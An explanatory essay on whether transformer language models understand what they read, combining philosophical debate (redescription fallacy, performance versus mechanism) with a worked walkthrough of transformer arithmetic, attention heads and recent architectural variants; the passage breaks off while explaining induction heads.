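# Meaning and Understanding in Transformer Language Models

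## What would it be for a language model to understand?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, nearly all of which use the transformer, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Given a reference letter that praises a colleague only for punctuality, such a model can infer that the writer probably has nothing better to report. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says the field "remains deeply divided" on whether a system that draws this inference understands what it reads. The disagreement is partly about how the models work and partly about what people mean by "understand".

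### Tokens, weights and vectors

A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and replaces each with its number in that list. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbers 359, 71 and 66291. A linguist would cut the word differently, but the list reflects which strings of characters turn up often, and the pieces need not mean anything.

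From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a decent model gives "be" a high probability. To produce a longer text, the surrounding software picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the result. Engineers call each run a forward pass, and a reply of three hundred tokens takes about three hundred of them.

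The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, put the usual count between ten billion and a trillion. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are no better than chance. Training then runs the model on existing text, where the next token is already known, and scores each prediction with a penalty called the loss. The standard loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in a direction that would have made the loss smaller. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations, which are the numbers the model computes from its weights for a particular text,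 still vary from one text to another.

Training has two stages. Pretraining, the stage just described, uses an enormous quantity of text and code, often trillions of words. It produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training makes the base model usable. Developers train it further on examples of good replies. They also ask people to rank several replies to the same prompt, train a second model to predict those rankings, and then adjust the first model's weights to produce replies that score well, rather than to predict the next token of an existing text.

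A language model takes in token numbers and produces probabilities, and in between it works on vectors. A vector is a list of numbers, and in a large model each token's vector is thousands of numbers long. A vector of just two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Suppose the first number, how far the arrow reaches to the right, tracked sport, and the second, how far it reaches upwards, tracked animals. Keller and Eisenmann describe how the vector for "bat" might begin with something of both and lose the animal part once the model has taken in an earlier "baseball". The arrow would then swing from (2, 2) to, say, (3, 0.5).

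A property can correspond to a direction that mixes many of the numbers in a vector, rather than to a single number. To measure how far a vector extends along a direction, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. For the vector (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), this gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Researchers call a direction a "feature" if it tracks some property. It is a hypothesis that models store properties this way, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews a good deal of evidence for it.

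### Four questions

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about a shortcut across a frozen pond, and the chatbot outputs "The ice will not hold you." At least four questions remain open.

1. Does the output have meaning? The words might amount to a claim about the ice, true or false depending on the pond, or they might be a pattern that readers take for a claim.
2. Do the model's internal states have content? Perhaps some activation is about the ice, so that it would be mistaken if the ice were thick.
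3. Does the system understand what it has put out, or anything about ice?
4. Is there an agent who means something by the words? In other words, is anybody warning the walker?

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, treats linguistic meaning, internal representation, belief and agency as separate debates, each with its own theories and kind of evidence. People conflate these debates in conversation and in some of the technical literature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for a part of the model and for the property that part tracks. Philosophers call the part the vehicle and what it is about the content. For example, if a direction among the model's activations tracked thin ice, the direction would be the vehicle and thin ice would be the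 content.

The pond sentence shows how much the answers can differ. A program that consisted only of a vast table of questions and stored replies could print it. The sentence would still be good English, and a walker who relied on it might avoid falling in, but nothing in the table would be about ice, and no one would be issuing a warning. Suppose the program also had a single internal number whose function was to rise when the text described thin ice, and which made "will not hold" more probable. That number could be wrong, so it arguably has content. But the program still could not relate thin ice to weight or to a thaw, so it would hardly understand ice.

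A much richer model might relate them all. It could give sensible answers on whether the ice would hold a cat, or the same walker after another week of frost, and might still have no intention of telling anyone anything. People can have the intention without the understanding. Suppose a visitor to Finland has learned the Finnish for "The ice will not hold you" by ear, and shouts it because a friend said it keeps children off the pond. The sentence is meaningful and the visitor is certainly warning the children, but doesn't understand the words.

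Some theories make the four answers depend on one another. If words mean something only when a speaker intends them to, then without an agent the chatbot's sentence has no meaning, however many facts about ice its activations track. So to assess a claim that language models "have meaning", or that they do not, a reader needs to know which of the four the speaker has in mind and which theory the claim relies on.

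### Grasping how things connect

Philosophers who write about understanding in general start from the fairly ordinary idea that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, trace this idea through several authors and make it testable by adopting the philosopher James Woodward's suggestion that someone who sees the connections can answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" Beckmann and Queloz start from the same idea. On their account, understanding is more than a collection of facts, and it shows in how one handles new circumstances and counterfactual cases.

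Someone who understands why a frozen pond is unsafe today, rather than having merely memorised that it is, knows that the load ice can bear depends on its thickness and on how the load is spread. They can then work out whether the ice would hold a cat, or a walker lying flat on a ladder, without having met either case. Such understanding comes in degrees and is about a particular subject, so a system might understand ice well and grief poorly. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend asking whether a particular system understands a particular subject.

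Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that a system understands a property of a target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles link that model to the target, and the model supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks current systems often meet this standard, but in what the paper calls a fractured form, meaning that the internal model does not match the symbols scientists would use and only weakly unifies its subject.

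This notion does not require experience or intention, and some philosophers think it leaves out what matters most. One group holds that understanding requires consciousness. Chen and colleagues describe someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and then sees the two to scale, as a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. This person gains something that a being without experience could perhaps never have. But feeling that one understands is a poor guide to whether one does. Even where experience helps, as with love or grief, it may be how people acquire the right internal model, and the understanding may consist in the model.

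Another requirement is intention, because understanding language is partly a matter of using it to communicate something. A related requirement is responsibility. A person who calls across a pond that the ice will not hold can be asked for reasons and blamed if the warning was careless, and on some views a speaker who cannot be held responsible in this way does not fully understand the assertion. People who set these requirements may accept everything engineers report about a model's internals and still deny that it understands. They disagree with someone like Freeborn about which achievement should count as understanding, and experiments should not be expected to settle that disagreement. Experiments can help with the narrower question of whether a model grasps how things connect.

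### Why the training objective does not settle it

A popular argument is that language models learn by predicting the next token, so predicting tokens is all they do, and something that only predicts tokens understands nothing. If the argument is sound, no experiments are needed to settle the question. Keller and Eisenmann quote a version from David Leslie, who holds that the models "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how often the strings occur together, and so lack the basic capacities for semantics.

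Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. They argue that it ignores post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and that it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. Their 2024 paper had applied the point more broadly, to any attempt to rule out a capacity merely by describing a system in lower-level terms, such as linear algebra or statistics. Describing a piano as a collection of hammers striking strings does not show that it cannot produce harmony, and describing a brain as a collection of firing neurons does not rule out its capacities either. Ruling out a capacity requires evidence that a system of that description could not have it.

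The mistake about post-training seems the less important of the two here. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, develop it by comparing two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers redesigned it for play. Grzankowski and colleagues hold that WD-40, designed to displace water, remains a water displacer although many people use it as a lubricant, because nobody reworked the formula for that purpose. Language models resemble Play-Doh, since post-training reworks them to answer questions and give advice. This is a reasonable account of what the models are for, but it doesn't show that they understand. A table of stored replies would also be for answering questions if its makers had refined it for that purpose, and it would understand no more than before. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves set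 aside the question of meaning.

Confusing the objective with the mechanism matters more, and it affects base models too. Take the text "It had thawed for three days, and when the horse stepped onto the pond, the ice". A model could give a high probability to "broke" because something in it relates thaw, weight and thickness, or because "the ice broke" is a common phrase. The training loss is the same for the same probability. Keller and Eisenmann compare evolution, which selects only for survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Training on a simple objective can also produce complicated mechanisms, but we have to examine a given model to find out whether it did.

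Exposing the fallacy does not show that any model understands, and not every argument from training commits it. Millière and Buckner allow that facts about an untrained model can limit what it could ever do, and there are mathematical proofs of such limits for transformers. The grounding problem, the worry that text alone cannot connect words to the things they are about, is also an argument about what the training data could teach, and it needs its own answer.

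### Why performance does not settle it either

The parties no longer disagree about language models' results, so ignoring the training and looking only at results would not settle their dispute. After the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with Claude, a model from Anthropic, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the feat "truly, genuinely amazing" but disputed what it showed about AI.

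Chen and colleagues use two imaginary programs to explain why test results can fail to settle whether a system understands. Both programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of real measurements, while EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. If understanding consists in scoring well, LOOK-UP understands falling bodies better. If a score is only evidence of understanding, EQUATION may well understand them better, because it contains the relation between time and distance and LOOK-UP does not.

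A harder test would separate EQUATION from LOOK-UP. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives about 31 metres, while LOOK-UP gives nothing if its entries are for whole seconds. This is why new cases and "what if" questions are much better evidence than familiar ones. With real models, though, it is hard to be sure that a case is new, because the training text is so large that it may contain the test or something close to it. Language models are not tables of stored replies. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the models produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. The more serious suspicion is that they rely on shallow regularities that happen to correlate with the right answers.

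Failures are ambiguous as well. Psychologists test whether children can track another person's false belief, such as the belief that a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" contains chocolate. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, passed many such tests, but often still attributed the false belief when Ullman (2023) made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that the model probably had no grasp of other minds. Pi and colleagues (2025) later examined such errors and found that many disappeared once the prompt stated that the person can see what is in the transparent bag. Perhaps the model could reason about beliefs but had failed to infer that people can see into a transparent bag. Or perhaps the extra sentence brought the prompt closer to something in the training text. We cannot tell which from the answers alone.

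## What does a transformer compute?

Anyone who has a language model's weights can follow the calculation that produces its answers, though the answers alone do not reveal it. The calculation uses ordinary arithmetic plus square roots, exponentials, sines and cosines, and a person with enough time could do it on paper. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which was designed for translation. It had an encoder, which processed the original sentence, and a decoder, which produced the translation one token at a time. Most language models keep only the decoder, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard equations for it.

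A transformer language model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer adds information from earlier positions to each vector, and then a feed-forward layer transforms each vector separately. After the last block, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Engineers often call a whole block a "layer", so a 40-layer model has 40 attention layers and 40 feed-forward layers.

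### From a token to a vector

The model has a table, the embedding matrix W_E, with one row of numbers for each token in its list. The first step is to look up the row:

x = row t of W_E

where t is the token's number. The rows are part of the model's weights. A current model from the Chinese company DeepSeek has 5,120 numbers in each row, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, gives the length of its token list as 129,280, so the table alone holds about 660 million weights.

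A token gets the same starting vector wherever it occurs, so any difference between "bank" after "river" and "bank" after "loan" has to come from the later steps.

A toy model with two numbers per vector can show how that happens. I made up its values to keep the arithmetic simple. The first number stands for water and the second for money. "River" starts as (2, 0), "loan" as (0, 2) and "bank" as (1, 1). The model has one block with one attention head, and its input is "river bank".

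The lookup also takes no account of word order. Vaswani and colleagues dealt with this by adding a second vector to x, which depends only on the token's position:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

Here pos is the position, d is the length of the vector and i counts its pairs of numbers. The first pair goes through a full cycle about every six tokens, while the slowest pairs take tens of thousands. The pattern across all the pairs identifies the position, as the hands of a clock together identify the time. Vaswani and colleagues also tried learning the position vectors during training and got nearly identical results. Most current models encode position during attention instead, and the toy leaves position out.

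### Normalisation

Each layer adds something to the vector, so its size can drift as it goes through the stack. Before each layer, the model therefore makes a rescaled copy for the layer to work on. The older method is LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

μ is the mean of the numbers in x and σ is their standard deviation. γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the rescaling did the useful work and that models could do without subtracting the mean. Their replacement, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square:

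RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d)

and g is again a learned vector. On two sets of test translations, a model with RMSNorm scored 22.4 and 23.7 on a standard measure of quality, against 22.6 and 23.6 with LayerNorm. Across all the models they tried, running time fell by between 7% and 64%. Many current models use RMSNorm.

In the toy example, g is (1, 1). The RMS of (2, 0) is √2, or about 1.41, so "river" becomes (1.41, 0). The RMS of (1, 1) is 1, so "bank" stays the same. LayerNorm would not work here, because subtracting the mean would turn "bank" into (0, 0). In a vector of several thousand numbers, the same subtraction removes only one of that many directions.

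Multiplying a vector by ten does not change its RMS-normalised copy, so the layers respond to the vector's direction, not its length. Length still matters indirectly, because later additions change a long vector's direction less.

### Attention

Attention is the only step in which information passes from one position to another. An attention head has three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying a vector by it means taking the product described earlier with each row in turn. From the normalised vector x̂ at each position, the head computes a query, a key and a value:

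qᵢ = W_Q x̂ᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K x̂ᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V x̂ᵢ

The names suggest a search in which a query finds matching keys and retrieves their values, but the matching is only multiplication. For the token at position i, the head scores every position j up to and including i:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d_k

where d_k is the length of the query and key vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head's result is the average of the values under those weights:

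aᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / (e^(sᵢ₁) + … + e^(sᵢᵢ))

oᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + … + aᵢᵢvᵢ

The toy example uses identity matrices for W_Q, W_K and W_V, which leave a vector unchanged. The score of "bank" with "river" is (1 × 1.41 + 1 × 0)/√2 = 1, and its score with itself is (1 + 1)/√2 = 1.41. The exponentials of these scores are about 2.72 and 4.11, which sum to 6.83, so the attention weights for "bank" are 2.72/6.83, or about 0.40, on "river" and 0.60 on itself. The head outputs 0.40 × (1.41, 0) + 0.60 × (1, 1), which is about (1.16, 0.60).

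Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from becoming too large. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the d_k entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k. With 64 entries, a typical score would be around 8 in size. Softmax on the two scores 8 and 0 gives the first position more than 99.9% of the weight, and the gradients are then so small that training can barely adjust the model's parameters. Dividing by √64 reduces the 8 to 1, and the split becomes about 73% to 27%.

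Computers do this for all positions at once. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole calculation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k + M)V

where Kᵀ is K with its rows and columns swapped. M is the causal mask, a grid with 0 wherever position j is at or before position i and −∞ wherever it comes later. Because e^(−∞) is 0, later tokens get no weight. "River" can attend only to itself, although the computer already has "bank". During training this allows one pass over a text to produce a prediction at every position without giving away the answers.

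Because of the mask, the vector at "bank" in "the bank of the river" contains no information from "river". A reader can look back and reinterpret "bank", but the model cannot revise that vector and can only draw on both words at later positions.

### Several heads and one sum

A single head produces one weighted average. If a token has to draw on its subject for one purpose and a distant adjective for another, the head must use the same weights for both, and the average mixes the two together. Vaswani and colleagues therefore gave each attention layer eight heads, each with its own three matrices. Their vectors had 512 numbers and each head worked with 64, so eight heads took about as much computation as one head of full width. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash computes 64 queries per token in each layer.

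The original description joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies the long vector by an output matrix, W_O. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, show that this is the same as cutting W_O into one piece per head, applying each piece separately and adding up:

Attn(x̂)ᵢ = W_O¹oᵢ¹ + W_O²oᵢ² + … + W_Oᴴoᵢᴴ

where the raised numbers label the heads and H is how many there are. On their reading, a head moves information from one position to another. W_Q and W_K determine which positions it comes from, and W_V and W_O determine what arrives. Which information the heads of a trained model have learned to move is a matter for experiment.

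The layer's output then joins the original vector through the skip connection:

x_mid = x + Attn(RMSNorm(x))

Elhage and colleagues call the running vector at each position the residual stream. In the toy example, if W_O is also the identity matrix, the stream at "bank" becomes (1, 1) + (1.16, 0.60), or about (2.16, 1.60). It started balanced between water and money and now leans towards water. The sum still contains the starting vector. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after this addition, but Ferrando and colleagues note that modern models normalise before each layer, and so do not normalise the stream itself.

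### The feed-forward layer

The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, with the same weights at every position:

FFN(x̂) = W₂ f(W₁x̂ + b₁) + b₂

x_out = x_mid + FFN(RMSNorm(x_mid))

The matrix W₁ usually increases the number of entries in the vector, and the matrix W₂ restores the original number. In the first transformer, the vector went from 512 entries to 2,048 and back. The learned vectors b₁ and b₂ are called biases, and many recent models omit them. The function f acts on each of the 2,048 entries separately. In the original design, f was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the others unchanged.

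Each of those middle numbers is a "neuron". Ferrando and colleagues rewrite the layer as a sum over neurons, which is easier to picture. Each neuron multiplies the incoming vector by its row of W₁, applies f, scales its column of W₂ by the result, and adds the scaled column to the stream.

Suppose the toy has one neuron with input weights (1, −1), output weights (2, −2), and no biases. The RMS of the stream at "bank" is about 1.90, so the normalised copy is (1.137, 0.841). The neuron's activation is 1.137 − 0.841 = 0.296, so it adds about (0.59, −0.59) to the stream. The result is about (2.76, 1.01), which leans towards water much more than before.

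If the text is "loan bank", attention moves the stream to (1.60, 2.16), the mirror image. The same neuron now computes −0.296, which ReLU turns into 0, so the neuron adds nothing to the stream. A second neuron, with input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−2, 2), handles this case. It outputs 0 after "river", and after "loan" it moves the stream to (1.01, 2.76).

In this example, one neuron without ReLU would push in both directions, but ReLU becomes useful once there is a bias. With a bias of −0.5, the first neuron would output zero for a slight lean towards water and respond only to a strong one. No matrix can do that alone, and without f, W₂ and W₁ would multiply out into a single matrix, however many neurons lay between them. What the neurons of a trained model respond to also has to be found by experiment.

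### From the last vector to the next token

After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has a row for every token in the list. This gives one score per token, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

z = W_U RMSNorm(x_final)

P(token t) = e^(z_t) / (sum of e^(z_u) over every token u)

To predict the next token, the model applies the unembedding only to the vector at the last position. Some models, including the original transformer, use the same table for the embedding and the unembedding.

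Suppose the toy model's only possible next words are "flooded", with row (1, 0), and "lent", with row (0, 1). The final normalised vector after "river bank" is (1.33, 0.49), and softmax gives "flooded" a probability of 0.70. Without the feed-forward layer, the probability would have been 0.57. This table shows the vector at "bank" for three texts, computed from unrounded values.

| | "bank" | "river bank" | "loan bank" |
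|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| After attention | (2, 2) | (2.16, 1.60) | (1.60, 2.16) |
| After the feed-forward layer | (2, 2) | (2.76, 1.01) | (1.01, 2.76) |
| Probability of "flooded" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability of "lent" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The blocks allow earlier tokens to affect the prediction. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no blocks, which looks up the last token's vector and multiplies it directly by W_U. At best, such a model can reproduce how often one token follows another in the training text, as "Obama" often follows "Barack".

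The surrounding software can always pick the most probable next token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities. The logits are divided by a setting called temperature before the softmax, so a low temperature favours the most probable tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "flooded" in the toy example rises from 0.70 to 0.84. The randomness in a chatbot's replies comes mostly from this draw, since the forward pass has no random step.

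### The loop and the cache

Each new token requires another forward pass, which in principle needs only the text so far. But repeating the whole calculation would be wasteful, because the mask prevents a new token from changing anything at earlier positions, so their keys and values in every layer stay the same. The software therefore keeps these keys and values in memory, in the KV cache. If the toy example continues with "flooded", the software computes a query, a key and a value only for "flooded" and takes the keys and values for "river" and "bank" from the cache.

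Engineers distinguish prefill, when the model processes a prompt and fills the cache, from decoding, when it produces the reply. Prefill can process all the prompt's tokens together, but decoding has to choose each token before it can compute the next. Many systems speed up decoding with speculative decoding. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a small add-on network drafts five tokens ahead, and the main model checks as many of them as seem worthwhile in a single pass, which can yield several tokens. The model can check them together because the mask makes the prediction at each drafted position independent of the tokens after it.

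The cache grows with the text. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* the growing part takes up 890 bytes per token, 1/437 of what it took up in the company's first model. At that rate a text of a million tokens needs about 0.9 gigabytes, compared with nearly 390 gigabytes in the older design.

In principle, the software could rebuild the cache from the text at any time. DeepSeek's servers, however, soon discard the part of the cache that serves short-range attention. If a user comes back later, the servers rebuild that part approximately, by rerunning only the last 128 tokens of the stored text. The activations for whatever comes next then depend slightly on where the stored text ended. According to DeepSeek, the effect on the quality of the replies is negligible.

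Each token also passes through a fixed number of blocks, so a standard model can use more computation on a hard question only by producing more tokens. "Reasoning" models do this by writing out long intermediate working before they answer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on the company's previous series, presents more efficient processing of long texts largely as a way to make more of this working practical.

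### What current models change

The transformer's design has changed little since OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka compares GPT-2 with models from 2024 and 2025 and remarks on how similar their structures still are. Such comparisons rely mainly on models with public weights, because companies often keep the designs of their strongest models secret.

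Most models now encode position by rotation. The method groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a sheet of paper and turns the arrow through an angle that grows with the token's position. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) gives the angle per position for pair number ℓ as

θ_ℓ = b^(−2ℓ/d)

where b is a fixed number called the base and d is the length of the vector. As with the sines and cosines, some pairs turn quickly and others slowly. The product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them. Rotation does not change the lengths, as *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) points out, and turning both arrows by the same amount does not change the angle, so only the distance between the two tokens affects the score.

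In the toy example, the query for "bank" points at 45 degrees and the key for "river" at 0, and their product before scaling is 1.41. Suppose each position adds 10 degrees, with "river" at position 1 and "bank" at position 2. The key then points at 10 degrees and the query at 65, so the angle between them grows to 55 degrees and the product drops to 1.15. The product is the same at positions 101 and 102. Some recent models, including Meta's Muse Spark Open, rotate only in the layers that cover a short stretch of text and use no position signal in the layers that cover all of it. The mask still gives those layers some indirect information about order.

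Feed-forward layers have mostly become gated. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed several versions, of which the most popular is SwiGLU:

FFN(x̂) = W₂(Swish(W₁x̂) ⊙ W₃x̂), where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z))

Swish is a smoothed ReLU, and W₃ is an extra weight matrix. Each neuron's activation is now the product of two weighted sums of the incoming vector's entries, so one sum can amplify, shrink or reverse the other.

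Many large models also split the feed-forward layer into smaller ones called "experts". A learned scoring step, the router, picks a few experts for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to their scores. In each layer, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash picks six of 384 experts for each token and also uses one additional expert for every token. Raschka, in *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, calculates that the model uses 2.9% of its main weights for each token it generates. Despite the name, an expert need not correspond to a subject such as law or chemistry. In the first few blocks of the DeepSeek-V4 models, a fixed rule picks the experts from the token's number alone, regardless of context.

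Attention has changed most, because it becomes expensive when texts are long. Each new token has to compare its query with every stored key, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the length. Of the 138 models that Raschka, in *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, counts, only four rely mainly on the original kind of attention. The alternatives, which many models combine, save work in different places:

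- Grouped-query attention, or a close relative, appears in 96 of the models. Several heads share one set of keys and values. A model with 33 billion weights in Raschka's gallery has 56 query heads but only eight sets, which makes its cache a seventh of what it would otherwise be.
- Latent attention, in 36 models, stores a compressed vector from which the heads can recover their keys and values.
- Sliding-window attention lets some layers see only the most recent tokens, often a few hundred or a few thousand, while other layers cover the whole text. Raschka counts 46 models with such a mixture.
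- Sparse attention uses a small, cheap scoring step to pick which stored entries a token will attend to. Most layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash use 512 selected entries plus the latest 128 tokens, out of a text of up to a million.
- Linear-attention hybrids, 23 in all, replace attention in most of their layers with a summary of fixed size, which each new token updates.

DeepSeek-V4 also adds a learned constant to the denominator of the softmax. A head's attention weights can then add up to less than 1, so the head can contribute almost nothing when no earlier token is relevant. In the toy example, a constant of 1 would lower the weights from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.35 and 0.53.

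Recent models also don't always pass every token through each block exactly once. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the upper 20 blocks take their long-range keys and values from the output of block 20, so most of the prompt's tokens never go through the upper half. Other models repeat blocks. Raschka describes GLM-5.4, from November 2026, as running 28 of its 78 layers twice for each token. The vectors that enter the stack don't have to come from text. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a separate network turns an image into a series of vectors, which the model inserts among the token vectors and processes in the same way.

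Most of these variants keep the same outline: a running vector for each position, some mechanism that brings in earlier positions, feed-forward layers that work on each position separately, and a final softmax over the token list. *DeepSeek-V4* describes its models as transformers despite the changes. Only one model in Raschka's count, xLSTM 7B, has no attention.

### Meaning and the equations

None of these steps involves looking up a definition or observing a river. The equations do not establish whether the numbers mean anything, and concluding that they cannot would be the redescription fallacy again.

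Whoever made up the toy chose its labels, and if we relabel the first number "noise" and the second "colour", every result in the table stays the same. More generally, Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with all the matrices that connect to it, would not change the model's behaviour. If we turn the toy by 45 degrees, "river" starts at (1.41, 1.41) and "bank" at (0, 1.41). Neither number on its own tracks water any longer, yet "flooded" still gets 0.70. A single entry in the stream therefore has no built-in meaning, so anyone looking for features there has to look for directions. Neurons are different because ReLU acts on each one separately, so rotating them would change the output. Ferrando and colleagues give this as a reason to think single neurons are more likely to be meaningful on their own.

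Suppose next that a lender calls itself River Bank, and the text is about its mortgages. The toy would still raise the first number for "bank", lower another, and predict "flooded". It has made a mistake if the first number is about water, but not if the number is about nothing. The arithmetic is the same either way, so to choose between these descriptions we need a theory of what makes an internal state about something, and evidence of how the state arose and what the model uses it for.

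The equations show that a transformer does more than tally which words have followed which. Its design allows what it has learned about one word to carry over to similar ones. A tally of word pairs has no entry for a pair that never occurred. But if training had given "stream" a vector close to that of "river", say (1.8, 0.2), the toy model would give "bank" after "stream" the vector (2.72, 1.09), almost the same as after "river", even if "stream" and "bank" had never appeared together in any text. Whether "stream" does get such a vector depends on the training.

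An untrained transformer with random weights runs the same equations as a trained one but produces gibberish. If the trained model understands something that the untrained one does not, the difference must lie in the weights. These can hold very different kinds of mechanisms at once. Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that language models memorise some passages word for word and learn statistics about short sequences of tokens, and they argue that the same models also develop more general mechanisms.

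DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has the simpler kind built in. In addition to its 552 billion main weights, it has 196 billion in lookup tables for sequences of two, three and four tokens. At two of its 40 layers, the model scales the entries it finds to suit the context and adds them to the stream. It may rely largely on such a table to complete a familiar phrase, while a question about a thawing pond could draw on a quite different process in the same forward pass.

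## How does attention fit a word to its context?

In the toy model, one attention head was enough to shift "bank" towards water after "river" and towards money after "loan". Trained models have to handle harder cases. "Lamb" means an animal in "friendly lamb" and a meat in "marinated lamb", and to work out which of two people lives in France, a model has to match each name with the right country. All these cases depend on attention, because it is the only part of a standard transformer that can bring in information from earlier words.

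### Where a head looks and what it copies

Elhage and colleagues merge a head's four matrices into two, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K and W_OV = W_O W_V. The head's score for positions i and j is then

sᵢⱼ = x̂ᵢᵀ W_QK x̂ⱼ / √d_k

and the vector it adds to the stream at position i is

aᵢ₁W_OV x̂₁ + … + aᵢᵢW_OV x̂ᵢ

W_QK determines which words the head attends to, and W_OV determines what it copies from them. Either can change without the other. If we keep the toy's W_QK but replace its W_OV with a matrix that swaps the two numbers in a vector, the head still gives "river" a weight of 0.40, but the stream at "bank" becomes (1.60, 2.16) and leans towards money. A picture of the attention weights would not show this change.

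The separation also causes errors. Elhage and colleagues studied models with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers, where a head that attends to "keep" can help predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head copies the same information from "keep" whether it is predicting the word after "in" or the word after "at", so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more probable.

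Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that help with ambiguous nouns such as "lamb". They used Pythia, a family of models with published weights from many stages of training. For 504 pairs of sentences, people had rated how closely related the two uses of a noun were. They checked how well the distance between the model's two vectors for the noun predicted those ratings. This distance explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for a model with 14 million weights and 52% for one with 410 million.

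One head in the small model gave the cue word, such as "marinated", 76% of its attention on average. But in "friendly sort of lamb" it attended mainly to "of", so it seems to favour the word just before the noun. Another head in the same layer still picked out "friendly". In the larger model, several heads picked out the cue even when words like "sort of" came between it and the noun, and they did so whether the cue was a noun or a verb.

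Setting W_Q and W_K to zero in the two heads of the small model clearly damaged its performance, more than doing the same to other heads in that layer. In the larger model, disabling six heads had a tiny effect, which had disappeared by the last layer. Its 384 heads may well have overlapping functions. Rivière and Trott leave open whether these heads treat "marinated lamb" any differently from "marinated pork", whose noun is not ambiguous. The heads may simply carry information about modifiers to nouns, and this may help with disambiguation among other things.

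### Induction heads

A head in a later layer can use what earlier heads have added to the stream. In models with two attention layers, Elhage and colleagues found that this produces "induction heads", which continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Virtanen" and, a page later, reaches "Mrs" again. If we treat each word as one token, the prediction works like this:

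1. In the first layer, a head at every position looks at the token just before and copies its identity. The vector at "Virtanen" now also carries the information that "Mrs" came before it.
2. In the second layer, the key at "Virtanen" reflects that added information, and the query at the second "Mrs" reflects the token "Mrs" itself. They match, so the induction head looks at "Virtanen".
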